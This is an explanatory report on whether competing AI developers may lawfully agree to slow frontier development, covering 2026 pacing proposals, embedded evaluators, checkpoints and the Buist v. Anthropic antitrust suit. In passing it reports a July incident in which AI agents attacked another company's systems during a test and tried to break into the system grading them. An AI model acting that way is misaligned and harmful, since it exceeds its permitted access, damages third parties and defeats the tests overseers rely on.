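# Agreements between AI developers to limit frontier development, and who should authorise them

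## What a coordinated limit is, and why competition law applies to it

A coordinated limit is an agreement between competing AI developers to restrict, delay or attach conditions to the development or release of more capable models. The parties would be frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Researchers had written about the idea before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.

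Competition law (antitrust law, in American usage) is an obstacle to agreements between AI developers to limit frontier development. It aims to keep firms competing, on the theory that customers get better and cheaper products when no firm can count on its rivals to hold back. An agreement to hold back is close to the central case of what the law forbids. Developers who want one therefore need either an argument that the law already permits it or a public body with the power to allow it. Firms that refuse to sign pose a separate problem, because they may undo the limit, or the signatories may use it against them.

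### Why a developer might want its rivals bound

Frontier developers usually argue that if a company worried about its own product slowed down alone, another would take the lead and the danger would remain. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that the company wanted developers to be able to slow down or pause so that safety research and social institutions could catch up.

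*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Anthropic attached an important condition. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. By Anthropic's own account, pausing alone would change who the front-runner is and achieve little else. If the least cautious firms caught up in the meantime, everyone could end up less safe.

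Felstead, who researches competition law and AI, treats this as a collective action problem, a description he takes from Amanda Askell and her co-authors. Suppose there are two developers, A and B. If B continues, A gains little by stopping, because it loses customers and researchers to B, and B's model is as dangerous as before. If B stops, A can take the market by continuing. Either way, A does better to continue. B reasons in the same way, so both continue, although each would prefer that both stopped. Each developer may also believe that it is more careful than its competitors, which makes the problem worse because continuing then seems responsible.

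Felstead cites as evidence the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risk, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, which he attributes to none being confident that the others would follow. That is plausible, but laboratories may have had other reasons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he thought a pause made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, so the extra months would have been wasted. A developer who held that view would have kept training even if every rival had been bound to pause.

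Developers may also want their rivals bound for commercial reasons. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A firm that sincerely fears its product wants that, but so does a firm that wants less competition. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, favours the second explanation and predicts that pacing would enrich established companies at the expense of newcomers. Nobody outside the companies can determine their motives, which helps to explain why American courts do not consider motive when judging the most suspect kinds of agreement.

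### Three kinds of agreement

"Safety cooperation" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about whether it is legal arises because people mean different ones.

Developers can share safety information, such as reports of what went wrong in testing, newly found vulnerabilities, and methods that outsiders use to get past a model's safeguards. Each company still decides for itself what to build and when to sell it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law, said that a similar practice, exchanging technical data on cyber threats, was unlikely to raise concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that their statement does not necessarily settle anything about coordination on development pace, capabilities or release dates.

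Developers can also adopt common safety standards, such as a shared test for dangerous capabilities or a shared audit. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argued that without such standards some firms cut corners and the public bears the harm, and that a purely voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant. A standard affects how firms develop a product and can raise their costs, but it need not stop anyone from developing one.

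Limits on development itself go further. According to Holland & Knight, an American law firm, developers might agree to restrict the computation used in training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. They might instead agree on capability checkpoints. Under a checkpoint, a model that shows a stated capability, such as breaking into software without human help at a certain success rate, must pass stated safety tests before its developer trains it further or releases it. Felstead summarises a fuller scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated and the models meet defined safety thresholds.

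In a hypothetical case, developers A, B and C agree that none of them will start a training run above a stated amount of computation until all three have passed a common safety test. Developers D and E train comparable models but have not signed. The agreement is a coordinated limit, A, B and C are its members, and D and E are outsiders.

The test is a common standard, and when A, B and C tell one another their results, they share safety information. The limit is their promise not to train until all three pass, and most of the legal trouble comes from that promise. If C fails, A and B must wait too, even if A passed months earlier, and customers who would have bought A's next model get it late. If the three had agreed only on the test and left each company to decide alone how to respond to a failure, they would have had a common standard but no limit.

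D and E may train the models that the members have put off, and the limit would then lose its effect through leakage. Large customers may also come to insist on the members' test while the members refuse to let D and E take it. That would be foreclosure, the exclusion of rivals from a market or from something they need to compete in it.

### The rules on agreements between competitors

In the United States the main provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court has long interpreted Section 1 to prohibit only unreasonable restraints, since almost any contract restrains trade in some way. For example, a promise to sell goods to one buyer prevents their sale to another. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so A does not violate it by slowing down on its own, even publicly.

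Courts have two ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their effects or motives. Holland & Knight lists these as price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions, and traces the rule to a 1940 Supreme Court decision on oil companies. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where a court considers the nature of the restraint, its history and the reasons for it, and weighs its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. It is not obvious that fewer catastrophes would count as a benefit to competition, though they would benefit the world. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by appealing to public safety.

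Which rule applies often depends on whether the restriction serves a larger joint activity. A baker who sells her shop may promise the buyer not to open another one across the street. The promise restrains trade, but few people would buy the shop without it, so courts allow it as an ancillary restraint, meaning a restriction that is lawful because a legitimate joint activity reasonably needs it. If A, B and C ran a joint testing laboratory and could show that its work required them to hold certain models back for a while, they could try the same argument. If they agree only to hold models back, the restriction serves no larger activity, and lawyers call it a naked restraint.

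The features that would make a limit work also make it easier to challenge under competition law. Felstead observes that firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defection establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A, B and C could reduce their legal risk by keeping their understanding vague, but then none of them could trust it.

The federal government, state attorneys general, and private parties who claim that an illegal agreement injured them can all sue. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss, and they can sue as a class on behalf of thousands of customers. Felstead thinks the prospect of years of such litigation deters companies even from cooperation that a court would eventually uphold.

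Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Article 101(3) exempts beneficial agreements that meet four conditions. Firms relying on this exemption must prove that their agreement meets them.

### The first legal analysis of AI cooperation

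Researchers had been proposing cooperation between AI companies for some years before lawyers examined it closely. *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by the competition lawyer Shin-Shin Hua and the policy researcher Haydn Belfield, appears to be the first full legal treatment of the question. The paper concentrates on EU law, which can reach any foreign company with customers in the Union and carries fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Even a gentlemen's agreement counts as an agreement under Article 101, and firms can break the article by making an agreement that they never carry out.

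Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation and thought the competition law risks of most of them manageable. Companies that publish their safety incidents run no such risk. Companies that exchange them privately should share no more than the purpose requires, preferably through a third party that aggregates and anonymises the data. Figures on the computing power behind a project need more care, because computing power is an essential cost for an AI laboratory and can indicate its future direction. Common benchmarks and audit trails will usually be lawful if they are written through an open process, firms are as free as possible not to use them, and any firm can get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

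Hua and Belfield were much less comfortable with cooperation that holds back research or products. Norms that only advise companies on responsible publication should be lawful, but norms that oblige competitors to withhold something altogether could be a restriction "by object". This is the EU's nearest equivalent to a per se offence, where the harm is so likely that the authority need not prove any effects. The companies could still plead Article 101(3), but Hua and Belfield expected them to struggle. The benefit of keeping research from malicious actors is much harder to measure than the lower emissions of a cleaner car, and a milder measure, such as publishing a redacted version, might be enough. They also saw a risk that influential companies would skew the norms against new entrants.

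In the harder cases, Hua and Belfield advised companies to act alone. OpenAI's charter contained a promise, known as the Assist Clause, to stop competing with and start helping any like-minded company that came close to building artificial general intelligence. They thought a company could adopt such a clause by itself but should not urge its competitors to follow. A company that then decided entirely by itself to slow its research would probably stay outside Article 101, but it could be in breach if it agreed the timing with the leading company.

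This is sensible legal advice, but it doesn't help a developer that will slow down only if its rivals do. None of the fourteen forms is a joint cap on training. The nearest are compulsory withholding and a coordinated research slowdown, which are among the forms Hua and Belfield found hardest to defend. Their conclusion that competition law need not be "an insurmountable obstacle" is well supported for shared information and open standards, but it offers very little help to A, B and C.

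Later writers have spent more time on what governments might do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories about antitrust scrutiny, and cites Anthropic's request for regulators to issue guidance on which safety coordination is permissible. Felstead called for clearer protections in a March 2026 Lawfare article, and in June discussed the coordinated pause as the sharpest form of the problem. By November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, had asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

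### Degrees of public involvement

Special protection can mean several things. The table runs from the least public involvement to the most.

| Degree | Who decides | Whom the decision binds |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The developers themselves, on their lawyers' advice | Nobody. A court may later hold the agreement illegal |
| Guidance | A competition agency, for firms in general | Nobody. The agency states how it intends to enforce the law; courts and private plaintiffs may take another view |
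| Business review letter | The US Justice Department, for one proposed arrangement | Neither courts nor private plaintiffs. The Department states only whether it now intends to challenge the arrangement |
| Authorisation | A public body, case by case, under a legal test | Enforcers, courts and private plaintiffs, while the members keep to its terms |
| Exemption | The legislature, by statute | Enforcers, courts and private plaintiffs, for the conduct and the kinds of liability that the statute covers |
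| Mandate | The legislature, or a public authority using legal powers | Every developer within its scope, including D and E |

The public debate has often used the word "waiver" for these without distinguishing between them. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a narrow waiver from Washington so that competitors can hold safety conversations. An agency acting on its own authority can promise only that it will not challenge an agreement itself. If the Justice Department wrote to A, B and C that it had no present intention of challenging their agreement, a customer could still sue them. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is more hopeful about the existing routes, though he too says that they offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

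Agencies can also withdraw guidance. In 2000 the two federal agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with a "safety zone" for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. Three frontier developers acting together might well have exceeded that share. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, began asking the public in February 2026 what should replace them.

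Authorisation best suits a single, closely defined agreement, but it no longer exists in its old form in the EU. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Companies such as A, B and C must now judge for themselves, without official approval, whether their agreement meets Article 101(3), and they learn whether they were right only if someone challenges it.

Exemptions vary in strength. Some American statutes limit what plaintiffs can recover without making the conduct lawful. Holland & Knight believes the existing statutes, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give pacing agreements only partial protection.

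A mandate differs from all of these because it requires no agreement between developers. Felstead writes that if a statute obliged every frontier developer to stop at a stated capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. The statute would also bind D and E, at least where the legislature has jurisdiction over them. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative, calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. Felstead considers action by Congress the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

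## The 2026 proposal to pace frontier development

The proposal developed through three texts: an essay from Anthropic in June 2026, a statement by employees of several developers in July, and an essay by Amodei in September. The first two called for the means to slow down later, while Amodei's essay called for developers to start slowing down.

### From an option to a plan

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June. Most of the essay describes how much of the company's own work its model, Claude, had taken over. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Favaro and Clark wanted the option of a pause because of this trend.

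Anthropic also explained why nobody yet had the option to pause. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Arms control negotiators have solved similar problems, but it took them decades. Anthropic promised research on verification and meetings with policymakers and other companies, but did not yet ask its rivals to sign anything. OpenAI had taken a different position in a report the day before, arguing that governments rather than any single laboratory should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

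The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

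The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, supports the request and likewise describes it as preparation for future coordination. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have had the regulatory climate in mind. Because vague language also makes a statement easier to sign, the long list of names is weak evidence that people inside the companies would accept any particular limit, though it is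 good evidence that they were worried.

The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety were less cautious. On 4 September they called on all frontier developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Their letter, on the New York State Assembly website (2026), describes coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Federal law might forbid such an agreement, and the lawmakers' letter could not make it lawful.

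Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* eight days later. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second is that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet. By "pacing" he means that training continues, but companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He thinks this could greatly reduce the danger if it gave companies an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

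### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's first step is for each frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. He gives METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei notes that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees in the same way. According to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), the evaluators at Anthropic would have badges, desks and laptops, and the right to publish bad news.

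A company can do all of this alone, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Il Foglio considers the promise credible because Anthropic must spend money and give up confidentiality and some of its managers' freedom to keep it. The newspaper is more suspicious of the other two steps because they would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

Amodei also regards embedded evaluators as the main way to verify any later promise about pace. Suppose that developers A, B and C from the earlier example agree not to start a training run above a stated size. None of them would willingly open its records to the other two, and doing so would worry their competition lawyers. An evaluator inside each company could read its records and tell the others only whether it had kept to the limit. This arrangement resembles Hua and Belfield's advice that competitors should pass sensitive data through a third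 party. However, it would not fully meet the standard that Favaro and Clark set in June. Evaluators can inspect only what a company shows them, so they could miss a concealed data centre. They would also learn nothing about developers D and E, which have not signed.

Early experience suggests that evaluators' access will be a problem even inside willing companies. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator with restricted access might still confirm how large a training run was, but would find it harder to learn what the run was for.

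The evaluators' independence is also questionable. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with a contract that large could lose business if it reports that its client broke a promise. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, so the arrangement could still be useful, but rivals relying on the evaluator's findings would probably want a say in who chooses and pays it.

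### Coordination among companies in democracies

Competition law becomes a serious problem at the second step, which consists of common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He would prefer regulation, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". He therefore argues that companies should work together on standards while they wait for legislation.

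The support he asks for includes an antitrust waiver, and commentators describe its scope differently. Miller writes that it would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes it as permission to agree on limits. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes it as a narrow measure that would let developers coordinate on safety. Developers allowed only to discuss limits would still need someone to approve the limit they choose. If they were allowed to coordinate on safety, a court might have to decide whether a cap on training counts as safety.

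Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists limits on training computation, on the nature of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. These limits differ in how easy they would be to check and to get around.

Computation is the easiest to measure. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that capacity in use, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An evaluator could estimate the total from the company's equipment and logs.

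A fixed cap on computation can weaken over time because computation is only an input. If researchers find a method that needs half as much computation for the same result, a developer under the cap can train a model that would previously have needed twice the permitted amount. AI systems that help with research may find such methods faster, so the cap would weaken just as the danger that worries Amodei increased. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

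Limits on the nature of training runs would restrict what developers train models to do, or how. One possible target is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Developers might agree not to use it for hacking tasks, or not to give a model access to the open internet while it learns. Such a rule could address a specific danger without holding up harmless work. But a run that breaks the rule may use the same chips and electricity as one that complies, so someone would have to examine the tasks and code to check. According to thezvi, developers have been reluctant to give that kind of access.

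The clearest example of a limit on using AI to improve AI came in November, when Amodei proposed that Congress require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison makes sense because a fixed wait has a larger effect as development speeds up. If developers need six months to produce each new model, a wait of 14 days lengthens the cycle by about 8 per cent. If AI assistance cuts the cycle to one month, the same wait lengthens it by almost half, and a wait of 60 days triples it. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

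A capability checkpoint pauses training when a model reaches a set level of ability, whatever inputs went into training it. Suppose A, B and C set a checkpoint at a success rate of 50 per cent on a set of hacking tasks, and test their models at intervals during training. When A's model reaches 50 per cent, A stops training and runs the agreed safety tests. One might give the model a task that it could finish faster by attacking a system it has no permission to access. A resumes training if the model doesn't attack that system, and otherwise must correct the fault first. B and C, whose models score 30 per cent, continue training.

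A checkpoint therefore delays whichever developer is ahead and lets the others catch up. It is easier to defend as a safety measure than a general cap because it does not hold back a model that passes. But the delay gives the leader a reason not to sign unless the others promise to wait too, and that promise brings back most of the legal difficulty. A checkpoint also poses a technical difficulty, because its tests must be hard to cheat. In the July incident, the agents tried to break into the system that was grading them.

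Developers could organise any of these limits with or without an agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes four versions of their scheme. Developers might pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to enforce it. They might agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. They might use a single auditor and agree to pause if any developer's model fails its tests. Or the law might require them to test their models and pause if they find dangerous capabilities. The single-auditor version involves an agreement even if the companies never discuss their models with each other, because each has promised to pause when a competitor's model fails.

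A company can cap its computation, set checkpoints and observe a waiting period without an agreement. It needs one only for the assurance that its rivals will do the same. Axios reported that the July signatories thought no laboratory could risk slowing down without that assurance.

### Global coordination

The third step is mainly for governments. Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the arms control talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles.

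The newspaper's columnist thinks SALT is a poor model because satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether an AI inside is training its own successor or answering users' questions. He prefers the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which exempted underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. By that reasoning, the first global limits should cover whatever inspectors can observe, even if something else is more dangerous.

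He also cites a mathematical model of a race between two developers, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, this stops when the laggard comes to think that a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, and depriving it of chips does not have the same effect. The columnist objects that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to keeping chips from China and one sentence to sharing information about incidents with it. This criticism is fair if China's developers underestimate the danger. If they understand it and intend to race anyway, information about incidents will not help much. Chinese officials and state media reacted to the essay with hostility.

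### How the other companies responded

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. He agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" and gave no details. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Press reports often say that all three endorsed the plan, but Miller says that they endorsed "variations" of it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* similarly notes that neither Altman nor Musk accepted the plan in full. Altman's promise on evaluators was the only specific one in these replies, and OpenAI could keep it without the other developers.

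Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need a waiver, but Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Altman's position is legally sound for evaluators, and probably also for open safety standards, which Hua and Belfield thought companies could usually adopt lawfully. It is much riskier for a joint limit on training. Within days, four consumers had filed a class action that relies on public statements like these as evidence of an illegal agreement.

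Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that each company has its own incentive to fix its models. This is persuasive when faults harm customers, since a business will not keep paying for an agent that deletes its files, but less so when they harm others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not working for it, and a developer that bears only part of the cost of such an attack will spend too little on preventing it. Liability for damage could reduce this underspending, though not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer before it had paid.

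Other critics accepted that the race was dangerous but did not want its leaders to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can worsen the risks. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the first question to settle is whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins".

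### What developers had done by December 2026

The developers slowed down in some respects in 2026, but each announced its measures as its own decision. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed its wider development work, according to Holland & Knight. These measures were temporary, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve the model's security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. No particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

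Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company may not use it in research on future models, except for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. The difference suggests roughly how much longer Anthropic is willing to wait when its rivals must wait too.

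Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. This looks like the leakage that developers fear, although Google may have planned those releases long before, and six weeks is too short to judge from. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is some evidence, though only from a single morning, that restraint costs a company less than its managers suppose.

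None of these measures is a coordinated limit. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, but a company can match a competitor's public commitment without an agreement between them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading developers signed with President Trump in September, encouraged similar oversight across the industry. Amodei does not describe it as a limit on pace.

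Amodei's emphasis had also changed since September, when he described the second step as coordination among frontier companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. Most of the new essay is about legislation. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to set a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and to pace the frontier more generally. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Such a statute would be a mandate, but until Congress passes one, developers that want an assurance about their rivals' pace still have to get it from an agreement.

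## Buist v. Anthropic: the claim that a slowdown is an illegal agreement

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Buist v. Anthropic* is a proposed class action, which means the four need the court's permission to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The case could lead a court to decide whether competitors may agree to slow AI development, but it could also end long before then.

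### What the subscribers claim

The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that they hope to represent individuals in the United States who paid for subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini on or after 12 September 2026. They make a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products when each should have decided for itself how much it needed to slow down for safety.

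*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) sets out the sequence of events the plaintiffs allege. Amodei published his proposal on the morning of 12 September, and Musk endorsed it within about an hour. Altman then agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. On 14 September Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks.

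The plaintiffs also point to earlier contacts. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the July statement by AI employees, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and the plaintiffs allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since that month. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* places most of the alleged coordination on 12 September, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* dates its start to July. A September agreement would have to be proved mainly from the public posts, while the case for a July agreement would depend heavily on what the working group discussed.

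Price-fixing cases usually rely on evidence of secret emails or meetings. Stan points out that the plaintiffs in this case cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes. They present this as a strength, writing that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down for safety, and they do not claim that the companies' fears are fake. They object to a joint plan, which they call a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

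The plaintiffs want treble damages and an injunction. The injunction would prohibit joint limits on the pace of development, on computing power and training, and on release dates, but would let each company take safety measures alone. Anthropic could keep its six-week delay if it did decide on that delay independently, but three developers could not agree to hold back training until all of them had passed a test.

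### The state of the case in December 2026

The companies' responses to the complaint were due in mid-October. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the joint case and to invoke arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October. Arbitration sends a dispute to a private arbitrator, usually one customer at a time. Few people would go to that trouble over a few dollars, so a company that forces arbitration often avoids a class action altogether. On 16 November the judge denied SpaceXAI's request to separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

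The case was still a proposed class action, and no court had decided whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins had scheduled the initial case conference for 23 December.

In November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sought a much harsher slowdown, asking a California state court to stop the same four companies and Meta from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that the nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property. If the nonprofits won, the companies would be obeying a court order, so subscribers would have no agreement to challenge. A settlement in which the five competitors negotiated their own limits might well raise the Section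 1 problem again.

### Can public statements amount to an agreement?

An agreement under Section 1 does not need a contract or even a conversation. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, with all eight names at the top. He asked them to make rival cinemas charge a minimum price and stop showing double features. The distributors largely went along with him. The Supreme Court found that they had conspired, even without proof that they had spoken to one another, because each had taken part knowing that the letter invited joint action.

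The subscribers similarly argue that Amodei's essay was an invitation, which the other executives publicly accepted. But the film distributors also did what the letter asked. Altman's only specific promise was to admit outside evaluators, and "Dario is right" doesn't commit SpaceXAI to any particular action. Google reportedly kept releasing frontier models that autumn, which suggests it was not carrying out a slowdown.

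Section 1 prohibits the agreement itself, so the plaintiffs may not need to prove that anyone slowed down to prove a conspiracy. But without direct evidence of an agreement, they will have to infer one from the companies' conduct, which *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) makes difficult. In that case, regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories, and the complaint quoted one chief executive telling a newspaper that invading a neighbour's territory might make money but would not be right. The Supreme Court held that the complaint should not proceed. Companies often behave alike for separate reasons, so plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible.

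Three rulings from the weeks before *Buist* show how judges apply this. In August a federal judge in Massachusetts let students sue 32 private colleges that had allegedly agreed not to compete for applicants admitted early by another college. The judge treated a joint statement as direct evidence of an agreement, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed*. This helps the subscribers, who can also point to a joint statement. But the colleges' statement contained a promise to honour commitments that students had made to other colleges, while in the July statement AI employees asked the government to help develop tools for slowing down. A request to a third party is much weaker evidence of a promise between competitors.

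In September a judge in Illinois allowed a case against twelve cardboard makers to continue. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers' Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes the buyers' allegation that the makers announced price rises publicly and then raised prices at nearly the same time, in at least seven rounds. The makers denied that their prices had moved in parallel. The judge did not require the buyers to allege perfect lockstep, and found it plausible that the makers had coordinated six of the seven increases. Two days earlier a judge in New York had dismissed a case against makers of concrete additives. The plaintiffs had evidence of contacts between French executives, but no direct evidence of a conspiracy to fix American prices and no evidence of parallel conduct by the companies' American businesses, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern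 District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims* (2026).

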